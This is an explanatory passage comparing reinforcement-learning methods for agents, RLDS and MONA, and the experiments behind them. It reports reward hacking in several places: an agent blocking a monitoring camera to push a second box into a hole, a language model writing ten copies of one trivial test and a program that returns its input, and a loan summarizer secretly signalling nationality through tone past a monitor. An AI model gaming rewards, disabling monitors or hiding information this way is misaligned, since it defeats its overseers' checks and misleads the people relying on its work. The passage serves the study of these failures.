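*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list but drops the requirement for an exact test. Its method, RLDS, addresses cases where two attempts get the same score but fail in different ways. For example, two attempts at a science experiment both score 0.4, but in one the agent fails to gather all the materials, and in the other it gathers them but misinterprets the result. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, although the agent should learn different things from them.

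The designer writes a fixed list of subtasks and gives each a weight $\varphi_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. The list for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments, has six entries, including identifying the necessary objects (0.20) and applying correct scientific principles (0.15). These are closer to skills than to subgoals, because nothing in the simulator shows when the agent has completed them.

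In each round of training, the agent makes six attempts at a task, and the environment scores each one. The same language model then reads each attempt, grades every subtask from 1 to 5, and names a pivot, the turn that mattered most for that subtask. It also analyses up to three of the worst failures and retries each from the turn where it went wrong. The retries and the original attempts form one group.

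RLDS divides each attempt's reward among the subtasks according to their grades:

$$r_{i,k} = R_i \times \frac{g_{i,k} - 1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j} - 1)} .$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the grade of subtask $k$ in attempt $i$. A grade of 1 means critical failure and earns no share. The advantage for a subtask is its share minus the group's average share for that subtask.

Suppose there are only two subtasks, gathering materials and interpreting the result, and only the two attempts that scored 0.4. Each cell gives the grade, the share and the advantage.

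| Attempt | Gathering | Interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0.1, −0.1 | 4, 0.3, +0.1 |
| B | 4, 0.3, +0.1 | 2, 0.1, −0.1 |

GRPO would give both attempts an advantage of zero. RLDS encourages the gathering in attempt B and discourages the interpretation. To apply this to particular tokens, it calculates

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_k \varphi_k\, A_{i,k}\, m_k(t) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the attempts' advantages across the batch. The function $m_k(t)$ is a bell curve centred on the pivot, scaled so that its average over the attempt is 1.

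Suppose attempt B has ten turns of equal length, the pivots are turns 3 and 8, and both weights are 0.5. Before division by $\sigma$, the tokens in turn 3 receive about +0.20, those in turn 8 about −0.20, and those in turn 5 only +0.02. If both pivots were on the same turn, the two advantages would cancel and every token would receive zero, as in GRPO. Terzolo and colleagues therefore recommend subtasks that happen at different stages. When they used general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the pivots tended to fall on the same turn.

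The shares of an attempt always add up to its reward, so the model can't earn more by grading itself generously. This prevents an agent from gaining by collecting a subgoal reward over and over. But it has two drawbacks. If the reward for an attempt is zero, every share is zero, however well the agent did on some of the subtasks. And when the reward isn't zero, a higher grade on one subtask lowers the shares of the others. Suppose two attempts both earn a reward of 1, one with grades of 5 and 5 and the other with grades of 5 and 3. The first subtask gets a share of 0.5 in the better attempt and 0.67 in the worse one, so RLDS discourages the better attempt's work on that subtask even though that work earned the top grade.

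### What the RLDS experiments measured

Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. Arbitrary letters mark the holes and safe squares, so the agent has to learn what the letters mean. In HotpotQA, it answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and in DeepResearch it writes long answers with citations. The table compares RLDS with GRPO.

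| Task | Turns allowed | Reward | Change in reward | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 30 | Partial credit | +26.7% (± 4.8) | −10.9% |
| FrozenLake | 10 | 1 or 0 | +11.7% (± 3.8) | +139.0% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | Match with the correct answer | +1.9% (± 5.1) | +125.9% |
| DeepResearch | 10 | Mostly a grade for the answer | +0.7% (± 1.7) | +64.0% |

RLDS clearly helped on two tasks and made no reliable difference on the others. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this to how much the subtasks varied. In ScienceWorld, agents often did well on one subtask and badly on another in the same attempt, and the average pivots ranged from about turn 2 to turn 13.

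The margins of error cover only the choice of test examples, not how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. The paper also reports the best score during each run, which makes every method look somewhat better than its final agent.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting the reward. The gains in the table are over plain GRPO, whose agents had no retries and no written analysis of their mistakes. A second baseline had both and used ordinary GRPO advantages, so it is the better comparison. The paper doesn't test removing the reward shares, the subtask weights or the pivots one at a time. In FrozenLake, a failed attempt earns zero, so its shares are also zero and can't reward partial progress. The gain there must come from something else, such as the retries, the pivots, or the way RLDS divides credit within successful attempts.

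Besides reward, the study measured training time and how the subtask grades and advantages behaved. It did not test whether agents followed instructions, avoided forbidden actions or stopped when told. It could have counted falls into holes in FrozenLake, which the reward does not distinguish from running out of turns. The method uses subtasks only during training, and the finished agent has no high-level policy and no subgoal input that a person could change.

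The reward functions do contain protections against unintended behaviour. In some ScienceWorld tasks, an agent can earn partial credit by choosing an answer without doing the experiment. Terzolo and colleagues found this exploit and added a rule that cuts the reward by 75% if the agent scores at least half marks on such a task without using any experimental command. Without that rule, RLDS would have given the exploit credit. With equal weights, an attempt's subtask advantages add up in proportion to its reward minus the group's average, so a cheat that earns an above-average reward gains credit overall.

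### MONA leaves later rewards out

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address exploits that take several steps to set up. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses an action for the sake of all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) ,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

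The gridworld test, Camera Dropbox, has a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can exploit this by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 20, the intended route earns $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$ and the exploit earns $2 - 0.20 = 1.80$.

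Blocking the camera helps the agent only because it can then earn a reward for the second box later. MONA doesn't count that later reward when it trains the blocking move, and the overseer has no reason to approve of the move. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with PPO ten times with MONA and ten times without it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in their released data, ordinary PPO agents used the exploit in 91.5% of cases, while MONA agents never used it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In another test, agents that started out using the exploit every time unlearned it under MONA, so the method does more than steer exploration away from the exploit.

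The approval in this test was unusually good because Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the intended reward, then used its value function as the overseer. With noisier approval, agents had to consider rewards further ahead to solve the task, and when they looked too many steps ahead, the exploit returned.

Heath tested an overseer that had to learn what to approve. It consisted of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting the exploit. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance of blocking the camera. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly with one seed.

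### Two exploits by a language model

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also used the second step's reward to train the first step.

In one task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The reward for the program depends mainly on how many of those tests it passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Over ten seeds, MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

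In the other task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. By design, nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

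Ordinary training produced scores above this limit, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone in its decision. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the model's accuracy. MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

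The loan task also shows why approval must not depend on outcomes. In one version, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision using the summary, and the summary's approval depended on the result. The exploit returned because the summary's tone influenced the fixed copy too.

### How MONA differs from a subgoal reward

Both language-model tasks rewarded the intermediate step, but ordinary training still produced exploits. A subgoal reward encourages the agent to complete the subgoal, but the agent can still give up some of that reward to get a larger one later. MONA removes this incentive by not counting later rewards when it trains each step.

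| Method | What judges an intermediate step | Can later rewards train earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | Yes |
| BEACON | A test for changes in the environment | Yes |
| RLDS | The model's own grades, after the attempt | Yes |
| MONA | An overseer's approval, without the outcome | No |

The DoorKey agent repeatedly drops its key so that it can earn the reward for picking it up again. Dropping the key earns nothing by itself, and under MONA the later pickup reward gives the agent no reason to do it. But without the overseer's approval, the agent would also have no reason to walk towards the key.

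MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Removing the incentive for a longer exploit also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry one out.

Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In theory, MONA doesn't reduce performance if the approval equals the true value of each action under the best policy. If the approval comes from an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers won't meet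 the first condition. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because their risks were still limited and developers could usually detect and fix exploits.

### What changes outside a grid world

The basic learning problem is much the same for both kinds of agent, but the subtasks carry over less well. A language model can grade subtasks that a simulator cannot test, such as "applying correct scientific principles". This makes decomposition possible in many more tasks, but the grades can be wrong. In RLDS, the same model acts and grades, so whatever caused it to make a mistake may also cause it to overlook that mistake when grading. Terzolo and colleagues also needed several attempts to find a good list of subtasks for each environment.

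Knowing that a language-model agent completed a subtask also tells us less about how it did so. A DoorKey agent can pick up a key in only a few ways, but there are countless ways to write a summary. In the loan task, the model wrote one that passed that step's check while secretly conveying the applicant's nationality. The ten identical tests were correct too, so each step could look acceptable by itself.

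A language-model agent can also do things that aren't on the list of subtasks used to assign credit. A DoorKey agent has only a handful of moves, but an agent that can run programs or browse the web has far more options, and the list doesn't restrict them. Preventing an action would require a separate limit on the agent's tools or a penalty for that action.

The evidence on longer exploits still comes mainly from the Camera Dropbox grid, which Farquhar and colleagues used because long sequences were impractical to study with language models. Their language-model tasks had only two steps. In a 30-turn ScienceWorld experiment, an overseer would have to judge many more actions without seeing their results, and these experiments don't show how much performance MONA would lose.
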